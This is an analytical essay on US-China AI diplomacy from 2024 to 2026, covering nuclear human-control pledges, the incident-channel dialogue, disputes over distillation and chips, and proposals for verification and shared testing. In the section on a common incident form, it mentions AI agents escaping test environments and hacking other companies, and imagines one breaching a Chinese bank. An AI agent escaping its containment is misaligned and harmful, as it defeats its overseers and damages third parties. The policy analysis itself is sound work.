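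But Washington did not need the dialogue to reach its position. It had committed to human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China, however, changed its position between September, when it declined to endorse a document with similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul, and November, when it agreed. Expert talks that had been going since 2019 do not easily explain a change within two months.

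The meeting with Biden, who was about to leave office, explains the timing better than the experts' talks do. Beijing could give him something he had asked for, in a text it had helped to write. It gave up very little, because the statement provides for no inspections and defines no terms, and China had shown no sign of wanting to let a machine launch its missiles. The experts may have reassured Chinese officials that the idea was not a trap, but this is a guess, since no known public document shows a Chinese official giving their talks as a reason.

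The statement also shows that rivals can rule out something neither wants to do before they are willing to discuss the weapons they are building. China had suspended arms control consultations in July, and they were still suspended in November.

### The lapse of 2025

Geopolitechs reports that Donald Trump's administration was lukewarm about the talks after he returned to office in January 2025, and that most of the real negotiation over AI concerned chip exports and access to computing power. Many people had expected Trump to resume the talks. In February 2025 China signed the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States refused to sign it. By April American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145%.

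The scientists kept meeting, including in Shanghai that July. Their contacts continued through the year, as did joint research, but official talks on AI did not. This is hard to explain with the expert groundwork account, because the experts were as active as before and had the Lima statement to build on.

Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea in October 2025 and planned to visit each other's countries. The truce lasted through the next six months, but the two governments held no official dialogue on AI during that time.

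### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. It gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. The partners it named were mostly large American technology companies, and none was Chinese. Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same software, so they were exposed to the same flaws but could not use Mythos to find them. In 2025 Anthropic had already barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from using its models.

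Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Around that time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Mythos had been a "step function jump" in power and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. In the same answer, he said that the two "A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors. This is the closest the public record comes to an American official citing a technical development as the reason for talks with China, but Bessent did not mention any earlier cooperation.

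Trump was less enthusiastic. Asked about guardrails on Fox News, he said the two leaders had discussed them but that it was hard to agree on any while competing. He also said he wanted some.

Beijing was keener than Washington to present AI talks as an achievement of the summit. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. Its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), emphasized business and a "constructive relationship of strategic stability".

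CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from an American research organisation, offers one reason. It interprets Xi's talk of strategic stability as an attempt to extend the trade truce and buy time, particularly to head off new tariffs and export controls. A Chinese government with that aim would want an AI dialogue whether or not it expected to learn anything about AI safety. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) is friendlier in tone. It calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and credits the meeting with bringing AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In both accounts the dialogue is partly a way to manage the relationship, as it had been for the Chinese side at Geneva.

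Specialists outside government were cautious. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum run from Stanford University, said its contributors saw "uncertain promise" in the new channels, which no one used for the first four months.

### An AI meeting inside the trade talks

The first exchange took place on Sunday 20 September in Manhattan, during the eighth round of trade consultations. Bessent proposed that the two governments alert each other to serious AI incidents, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two sides did not discuss chip export controls. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) carried the official Chinese description of the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, words the Chinese government uses for most of its meetings with Americans.

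The next day, Bessent presented the proposal as settled. Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) quotes him as saying that both sides had agreed to open an incident line and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months.

According to the Chinese commerce ministry's account, which Global Times published, the agenda included AI, tariff reductions, new councils on trade and investment, and an extension of the truce. The officials in charge were US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who is responsible for China's economic relations with the United States. Neither had taken part in the 2024 Geneva talks.

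That change counts against one of the four routes to wider agreement, in which a standing institution makes the next deal easier. The Geneva talks created no secretariat or working group, and in 2026 the two governments added AI to an institution that already existed for tariffs.

The advantage of this arrangement is that Bessent and He meet often and have more direct access to their leaders than the diplomats at Geneva had. Its drawbacks are that the AI talks now depend on the trade relationship and that trade officials know little about testing models. Both governments could bring in specialists, but neither has named any.

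### Two versions of one agreement

After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes both accounts. The American wording comes from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from the State Council, China's cabinet.

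| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Purpose | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

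The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence", Berkowitz reported. Neither the Chinese text nor Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses the term. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, whereas researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people.

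The difference in wording is mostly stylistic for now, since both governments seem to mean the same technology. It could matter later if, for example, criminals used an ordinary Chinese model to shut down an American hospital network. Under the Chinese wording, this would plainly be an AI incident. But a future American administration that returned to the usual meaning of "superintelligence" could argue that the channel was never meant for such incidents, and Beijing could do the same if the incident embarrassed China. If the two governments intend to rely on the channel, it would be in their interest to agree on one definition.

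Neither text limits any AI model or requires any testing or reporting. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. During the visit, Trump repeated that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

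### What Beijing wanted from November

Chinese commentary after the summit was more ambitious than the agreement. On 28 September, the Chinese government called the dialogue an important pathway for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). The fullest description of its aims comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account that often publishes what Chinese trade negotiators want known. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites a person involved in the negotiations, who said the September meeting had been short of time and the governments would take up specific problems in November.

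Yuyuan Tantian lists three things the governments would do. They would discuss how to classify AI risks, including which behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would agree on which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. They would also place AI governance in a broader framework in which China participates fully and more countries have a say.

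The second item goes well beyond what Washington has described. A penalty for not reporting would oblige governments to use the telephone line, and someone would have to decide when a government had broken that obligation. The third item is the position China took at Geneva. It can appeal both to Chinese analysts who want the dialogue to produce working rules and to Chinese officials who want their country recognized as an equal in AI. Outsiders can't easily tell which purpose matters more to Xi.

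Yuyuan Tantian also interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could build trust with China first while the federal government moved slowly. California cannot make treaties, but it can regulate the companies that produce most of the leading American models.

### Distillation and chips

A series of quarrels about AI took place in the same months. The longest-running concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

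In a White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Chinese organisations were stealing leading American models in "industrial-scale" operations. *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (Axios, 2026) lists the memo among the strains before the May summit. On 8 September, three American security agencies repeated the allegation and named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026). Bessent discussed AI with He Lifeng 12 days later.

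In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

This dispute makes joint testing harder to arrange, because a tester and a distiller both send a model many questions and keep the answers. A test of 1,000 questions, each repeated ten times, produces only 10,000 exchanges, less than 0.1% of the number Anthropic said the three companies had taken. But a security official may still object, because answers from a test of hacking ability would be more useful to a rival than the same number of ordinary conversations.

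The two countries also remain divided over chips. Washington lets Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China its second-tier H200 under licence, but nothing better. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, describes a scandal at Nvidia that also clouded the summit. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes the reports.

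None of these disputes stopped the governments from meeting, even though Beijing had cut off eight channels over Taiwan in 2022. The most likely reason is that leaving the AI talks in 2026 would also have meant leaving the trade talks and losing the truce that CSIS thinks Xi was trying to extend.

### The Shenzhen summit and the missing round

On 10 November Bessent described his hopes for the next round in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report on the speech, quotes him as expecting the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also said that the incident channel had been agreed and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*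 (2026), from Russian state media, gives much the same account.

A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel was therefore still only a plan two months after the agreement.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug, but no resolution of the disputes over AI chips and export controls. The leaders also differed publicly on AI, with Trump warning that regulation could hold back innovation and Xi calling for the technology to be kept under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump told the assembled leaders that AI's "bad elements"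 needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

If Bessent's account is right, the summit produced one new commitment. He told CNBC afterward that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to the armed forces in general.

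The pledge's scope depends on which of Bessent's descriptions one uses. He referred first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation". Under the last version, a president could approve an air campaign and let AI choose every target in it. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, more than a week after the summit, that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Both governments put the 2024 Lima commitment in writing, so the new pledge is weaker in that respect.

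It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview covers the pledge, chips and trade but does not mention a session. On 24 November, the Chinese outlet Caixin published a column by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri on the next steps for the dialogue, with a picture caption that still described the round as scheduled for that month. By early December there was no sign of a published summary from either government, an agreed definition of an incident or a date for another meeting. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange they had promised. In either case, the detailed work on risk categories and reporting rules that Yuyuan Tantian described has produced nothing public.

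### Groundwork, shock or truce

The sequence of events allows a rough comparison. From January to October 2025, the experts were meeting while the governments fought over trade, and there were no official AI talks. From then until April 2026, the experts kept meeting under a trade truce, but there were still no official talks. Within about six weeks of Mythos appearing, the leaders had agreed to a dialogue.

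The summit had been planned since the previous autumn, and leaders save announcements for summits, so the dialogue might have appeared in May even without a shock. Bessent's interview is better evidence that the shock made the difference. He moved directly from the power of the new models to the need for a protocol, which suggests that Mythos changed the attitude of an administration that had shown little interest in AI talks before.

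There is less evidence that China felt the same shock. Yuyuan Tantian's concern with models that escape control could reflect it. But Beijing had sought recognition through AI talks since 2023 and had its own reasons for wanting more of them in 2026. If only Washington was reluctant, the talks did not require China to be alarmed as well.

The truce explains more of what happened afterwards, including why trade officials held the first exchange, why it took place during a tariff negotiation, and why neither the distillation charges nor the new chip rules ended it. It also explains why so little followed, since a government that values an AI dialogue mainly as part of a calmer relationship gets most of what it wants once the dialogue is announced.

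The expert talks probably influenced the contents of the official talks more than the decision to hold them. Experts had listed pre-release testing, shared definitions and incident reporting for years, so officials in a hurry could choose from those ideas. But the ideas were also common in companies and other governments, and no official on either side is known to have credited the expert dialogues with them. One can say with some confidence only that when the two leaders wanted something to announce on AI, people in both capitals already knew what it might include.

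Everything the governments have agreed since 2023 has also required little of either government. They have confirmed that humans should decide on nuclear war, and promised to exchange views and warn each other. The Shenzhen pledge might require more if someone defines it, but the dialogue's trade officials are the wrong people to do so, and neither government has announced that its defence ministry will take over.

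Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. If the AI dialogue continues after the truce collapses, it will be much harder to argue that the dialogue is a by-product of trade. Based on the record so far, I would not expect the dialogue to survive a collapse, because it has no staff, budget or published timetable of its own.

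## Proposals for technical AI safety cooperation, judged against the record

More than two months after the US and China agreed to hold an AI dialogue, neither has announced any technical work for it. Researchers, former officials and policy organisations have made many proposals, ranging from comparing safety tests to limiting how powerful models may become. Most of these proposals are based on the assumption that modest first steps will make larger ones possible.

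### Which work is safe to share

Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of technical work that rivals might do together. Verification research is work on ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power was used to train one. Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Infrastructure means tools and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what models can do.

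They then ask whether each kind of work would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Work | General advance in capabilities | Help to the rival | Exposed secrets | Openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely if it only confirms known facts | Unlikely for the same reason | Inspectors may learn about chips and site security | A partner may hide a backdoor in the tool |
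| Shared protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing practice | Minimal | Little, if they stay general | A country may bend the standard in its favour |
| Infrastructure | Tools may speed up ordinary AI research | Some, though all partners share it | May reveal national systems | Misuse of computing power, tampering |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect | Techniques for testing a model's limits can also improve it | Serious for tests of cyberattacks or weapons | Joint tests may give access to models |

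Evaluations are a less promising area for cooperation than one might expect because the methods testers use to draw out a model's full capabilities can also improve its performance. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A verification method, by contrast, only has to confirm what a developer has already declared. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against backdoors, the researchers suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

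This comparison covers risks but leaves benefits to later research, an omission that matters a great deal for spillover. A common glossary passes all four tests, but it would do little for trust because a government that intended to cheat would readily sign it. Verification research would help more because a working method reduces the trust that a later agreement requires. However, the favourable rating applies mainly to developing the methods, and using them could still mean letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre.

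### Where the two countries already agree

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which American and Chinese institutions already hold similar views. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers released with new models. They read the documents in the original languages and tagged 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two authors separately judged how far the countries' views on each subject overlapped, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team sensibly left out international declarations, because governments have less reason to please a foreign partner in their domestic rules.

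The overlap was strong on some of the least contentious subjects: making systems reliable, explaining them to users, using AI to improve safety, and consulting outside experts. It was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, auditing and model testing, and weak on privacy, liability and disclosing information.

Even when the two countries' tests moderately overlap, they can measure different things. A Chinese state-linked institute tested for hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography. American documents addressed how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what that person could already find online. Two governments could both promise to test for chemical weapons risks while one measured whether the model refused to answer and the other measured how useful its answers were.

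The American half of the study has also become dated. Executive branch documents account for 161 of the 189 American passages, and many of those passages come from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded.

Kimmel has more recent evidence from a poll of seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China and six experts involved in private dialogues. They rated 12 topics on how valuable and how feasible progress would be. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Topics that scored well on both measures included chemical and biological threats and the danger from non-state actors.

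Kimmel's poll had a small and unrepresentative sample of thirteen people, whom Kimmel knew or found through referrals. But the gap between the groups is plausible, since the officials had watched such talks fail. Kimmel wants a working group that starts with easy forms of information sharing and "ratchets up into genuine technical and political cooperation". The poll doesn't support the idea that cooperation would grow this way, because nobody asked respondents whether success on one topic would make success on another more likely.

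### How much to ask for

MacCarthy and Schonander propose that specialists from both governments meet regularly to compare how they assess and reduce a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The specialists would not negotiate, and neither government would act in return for action by the other. The agenda would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to restrict its open-source models. MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as an example. They argue that each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control, so the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

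They also endorse the idea of acting in parallel, which Sheehan (2026) explained more fully soon afterwards in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Sheehan wants each government to be confident that the other understands the risks, but does not expect them to trust each other and treats binding agreements as a bonus. Chinese officials can easily say that they take a danger seriously, but they will struggle to answer detailed questions about tests that nobody has run. Expertise is therefore a better basis for judgement than goodwill, because it is harder to fake. It has limits too, since a government that knows exactly how to test for a dangerous ability may also want that ability.

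Sheehan would reject a Chinese offer to do more on AI safety in exchange for chips, because a half-hearted concession would not make AI systems safer. Rejecting it may be right for safety, but it gives up a route to wider agreement that has some of the best historical support. France wanted Euratom in 1957, and Deng Xiaoping wanted American science in 1978. Each desire probably helped produce a much larger political deal.

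MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal involves no bargaining, so it has to rely on trust, which they expect to grow until the governments can discuss red lines and limits on releasing models. But meetings build very little trust if a hostile government would also be glad to attend them. The exchange they propose could run smoothly for ten years without leading to those discussions.

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whom they quote, is more ambitious. He thinks the dialogue could become a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. This would require an institution that can add rules as problems arise, as the American and Soviet navies did after 1972. But a captain could see when a Soviet ship broke the rules, whereas the source of a cyberattack is often unclear. Kimmel notes that in 2015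 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. The promise soon failed, and neither government trusted the other to judge its intentions.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants an "AI red phone" and talks about slowing the most advanced AI development. On 8 September, Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Taken at face value, his reasoning fits an assurance game, in which a government might accept a limit if it could be sure that its rival would too. It may also be an excuse for a government that wants to stay ahead.

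RAND's advice to build relationships between specialists early is in tension with its preference for non-technical subjects. In Ding's nuclear cases, regular technical work built the trust needed for more demanding cooperation, and RAND would restrict that kind of contact.

### The case against agreements

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that no effective agreement is possible yet. McGuire takes the Chinese complaints about chips at Geneva as a sign that Beijing sees such talks as a way to catch up. MacCarthy and Schonander portray McGuire as wanting this dialogue to produce limits on both countries' AI development, but the phrases they quote come from passages about agreements that Beijing would probably refuse today and about what it might accept if it were much further behind.

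McGuire therefore proposes tightening export controls until the American lead, estimated at eight months, reaches 18 or 24 months. China would then fear American models enough to want limits on them, and would expect the United States to catch any cheating. The dialogue would continue, but only on safety. It could lay a foundation for later negotiations, but would not change Chinese policy by itself.

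China's nuclear policy is a reason to doubt this plan. The United States has had a far larger arsenal for sixty years, and China has still not agreed to limit its own. Kimmel thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity because it does not want to negotiate from a weaker position, and that AI may follow the same pattern. McGuire also claims that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban Missile Crisis. That overlooks the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent, though the better-known agreements did come after the crisis.

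McGuire's account of Chinese thinking is harder to dismiss. Chinese military strategists have written that arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, describes a similar reaction in Beijing. When its author brought up American and Soviet nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Citing the Cold War as an encouraging precedent may therefore put off the people advocates most need to persuade.

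Other sceptics worry mainly about promises that nobody can check. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation brief that mentions AI only in passing, doubts that guardrails would restrain China unless someone could enforce or verify them. Harding would judge summits by whether China keeps its earlier commitments, and points to its slow purchases of American soybeans. Those purchases are weak evidence of how China would behave over AI, but a small technical promise with a deadline and a visible result would at least create the kind of record Harding wants.

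R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but opposes signing anything. It warns that finance ministries may negotiate binding commitments because these look like achievements at a summit, and that the United States could then restrain itself while China did not. It says the Moscow hotline was valuable for keeping rivals in contact during crises, "not for producing arms control treaties". The hotline's history largely supports this claim. But R Street would consider it undesirable for informal talks to lead to binding limits, so more convincing arguments that they do would give people who share its view more reason to oppose the talks.

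Some supporters also value the dialogue for reasons that could discourage China from taking part. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, told an audience that talks give Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She also mentioned understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Chinese security officials who read this would have good reason to send diplomats who have no sensitive information.

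### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments owned nuclear weapons and employed or paid most of the people who designed them. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government can share only what they tell it and promise only what it can make them do. Companies also have commercial secrets to protect from competitors at home. China's leading developers release most of their models openly, and neither government can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

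Safety work on AI can also make it more powerful, whereas a lock on a warhead doesn't make the warhead more powerful. RAND's clearest example is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to earn higher ratings. The method makes models less likely to say harmful things, and it also makes them much better products. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips. Sheehan would share, even with an adversary, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure safety that precisely.

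Software is much harder to count than missiles. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training a leading model may require 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a handful can run it. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copies. Chips are easier to track, because a few factories make nearly all the advanced ones and most of their computing power is in a small number of large data centres. Barnett therefore prefers limits on training to limits on models that already exist.

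Those limits would need constant revision. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between three and 60 every year. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, in two years it would take about 1,100 at the slowest of those rates and three at the fastest. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force, but a kiloton meant the same in 1990 as in 1974. An AI agreement that took half as long could be useless by the time it took effect.

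Rapid change can also create demand for cooperation, as Mythos seems to have done in Washington. Bessent said in November that the need to manage new kinds of risk would grow as the technology advanced, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If he is right, the agenda would widen because AI had become more dangerous, regardless of how the first talks went.

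### Joint verification research

A useful joint project could try to check whether a data centre ran the training job its owner declared. In one approach, the owner saves regular snapshots of the model during training. An inspector picks random intervals between snapshots, reruns the training for them on a machine both sides trust, and checks that the results match the saved snapshots. If the owner faked 5% of the intervals, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

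American and Chinese engineers could try this on older chips in a third country, with one team cheating and the other trying to catch it. They would not need to reveal their best models or let anyone into a working data centre.

This proposal could most plausibly enable an agreement that requires declaring the largest training runs and accepting spot checks. A limit on the size of those runs might come later. The proposal makes the best use of functional spillover, because the method has no purpose until governments decide where to apply it. It would also answer the sceptics' complaint that nobody could verify a deal, at least for known data centres. Finding hidden ones would require tracking chips from the factory onwards.

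These proposals lack a government that wants the rule they would support. The Joint Verification Experiment served a treaty that both governments had signed 14 years earlier, and no such treaty exists for AI. The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts is a closer match, because its scientists worked on verification before there was a treaty to verify. Formal negotiations followed because Eisenhower had made technical agreement his condition for them. Neither Trump nor Xi has set a similar condition. A public promise to open negotiations if the engineers succeeded would probably do more to bring about wider agreements than any improvement in the engineering.

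The Geneva experts' agreement broke down within five months, when new nuclear tests changed the data. AI researchers should expect new evidence to undermine their agreements too, and could agree at the start on how to update their figures.

### A common incident form

Governments would need to agree on what to report through the planned incident channel. Bucknall and colleagues note that they would have to define an incident, decide how serious it must be to report, and settle what information goes to whom. RAND found in January 2025 that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, which gives China a head start.

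Kimmel mentions AI agents that have escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Suppose one escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese bank. The bank would see an attack from American computers, and a message from Washington calling it an accident would help only if Beijing believed it. In 1967 Kosygin accepted Johnson's assurances partly because Soviet intelligence had seen nothing to contradict them. The form should therefore ask for details that the recipient can check for itself, such as the addresses the agent used, the times of the intrusion and the files it opened.

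If the form worked, the governments could next agree on reporting deadlines and on joint reviews of serious cases. A review that found a common cause might lead to a rule, such as one on how securely companies must isolate agents during tests. This would be adjacent spillover through a standing institution.

IAPS models its proposed incident dialogue on the 1998 maritime safety agreement between the American and Chinese militaries. That precedent is discouraging because the agreement was slow to produce rules and Beijing easily suspended the meetings. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are a better guide to this kind of channel, since rivals have used them to exchange messages in a fixed format through long periods of hostility.

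The missing conditions are laws that make companies quickly report incidents to their own governments, and a willingness to communicate when the news is embarrassing. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the military telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

### An exchange of test methods

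Comparing how the governments test models before release is the proposal most likely to start soon, because Bessent expects them to do it. The Carnegie Endowment suggests beginning with how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Specialists could explain who should be on such a team and how long it needs without sharing questions about viruses or techniques for bypassing safeguards.

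In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy supports this with the precedent of American and Soviet work on satellite monitoring and on-site inspection during the Cold War. The comparison does not quite fit, because those techniques let each country check the other's weapons, while an exchange about red teams helps each country examine its own models.

The closest precedent is American policy on locks for nuclear weapons. The United States could share information about basic locks in a speech, but it withheld information about complex ones from China. Advice on organising a red team is like the information about basic locks, while the prompts used to test whether a model can design a pathogen are more like the information withheld from China.

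The next agreement could be a common minimum test, or a promise to accept each other's results. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* presents information sharing as a first step towards certification. Under its plan, American cloud companies and websites that distribute models would have to ensure that foreign open models had passed American safety tests. Chinese developers would then have a commercial reason to want tests that both countries recognised, and might press their government to negotiate. But Beijing could also see the requirement as a trade barrier and retaliate.

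Before accepting each other's results, the governments would need to agree on what counts as dangerous, and the study of their documents suggests they do not agree. They would also need people who can make commitments as well as run tests. Asia Society finds that neither government yet has an institutional structure that combines technical skill in evaluating models with national security authority and diplomatic coordination.

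Even a modest exchange could provoke a backlash like the one after the Cox Report, especially while American agencies are accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Limiting the exchange to published methods would give critics little to attack, but participants could learn most of that material from the publications themselves.
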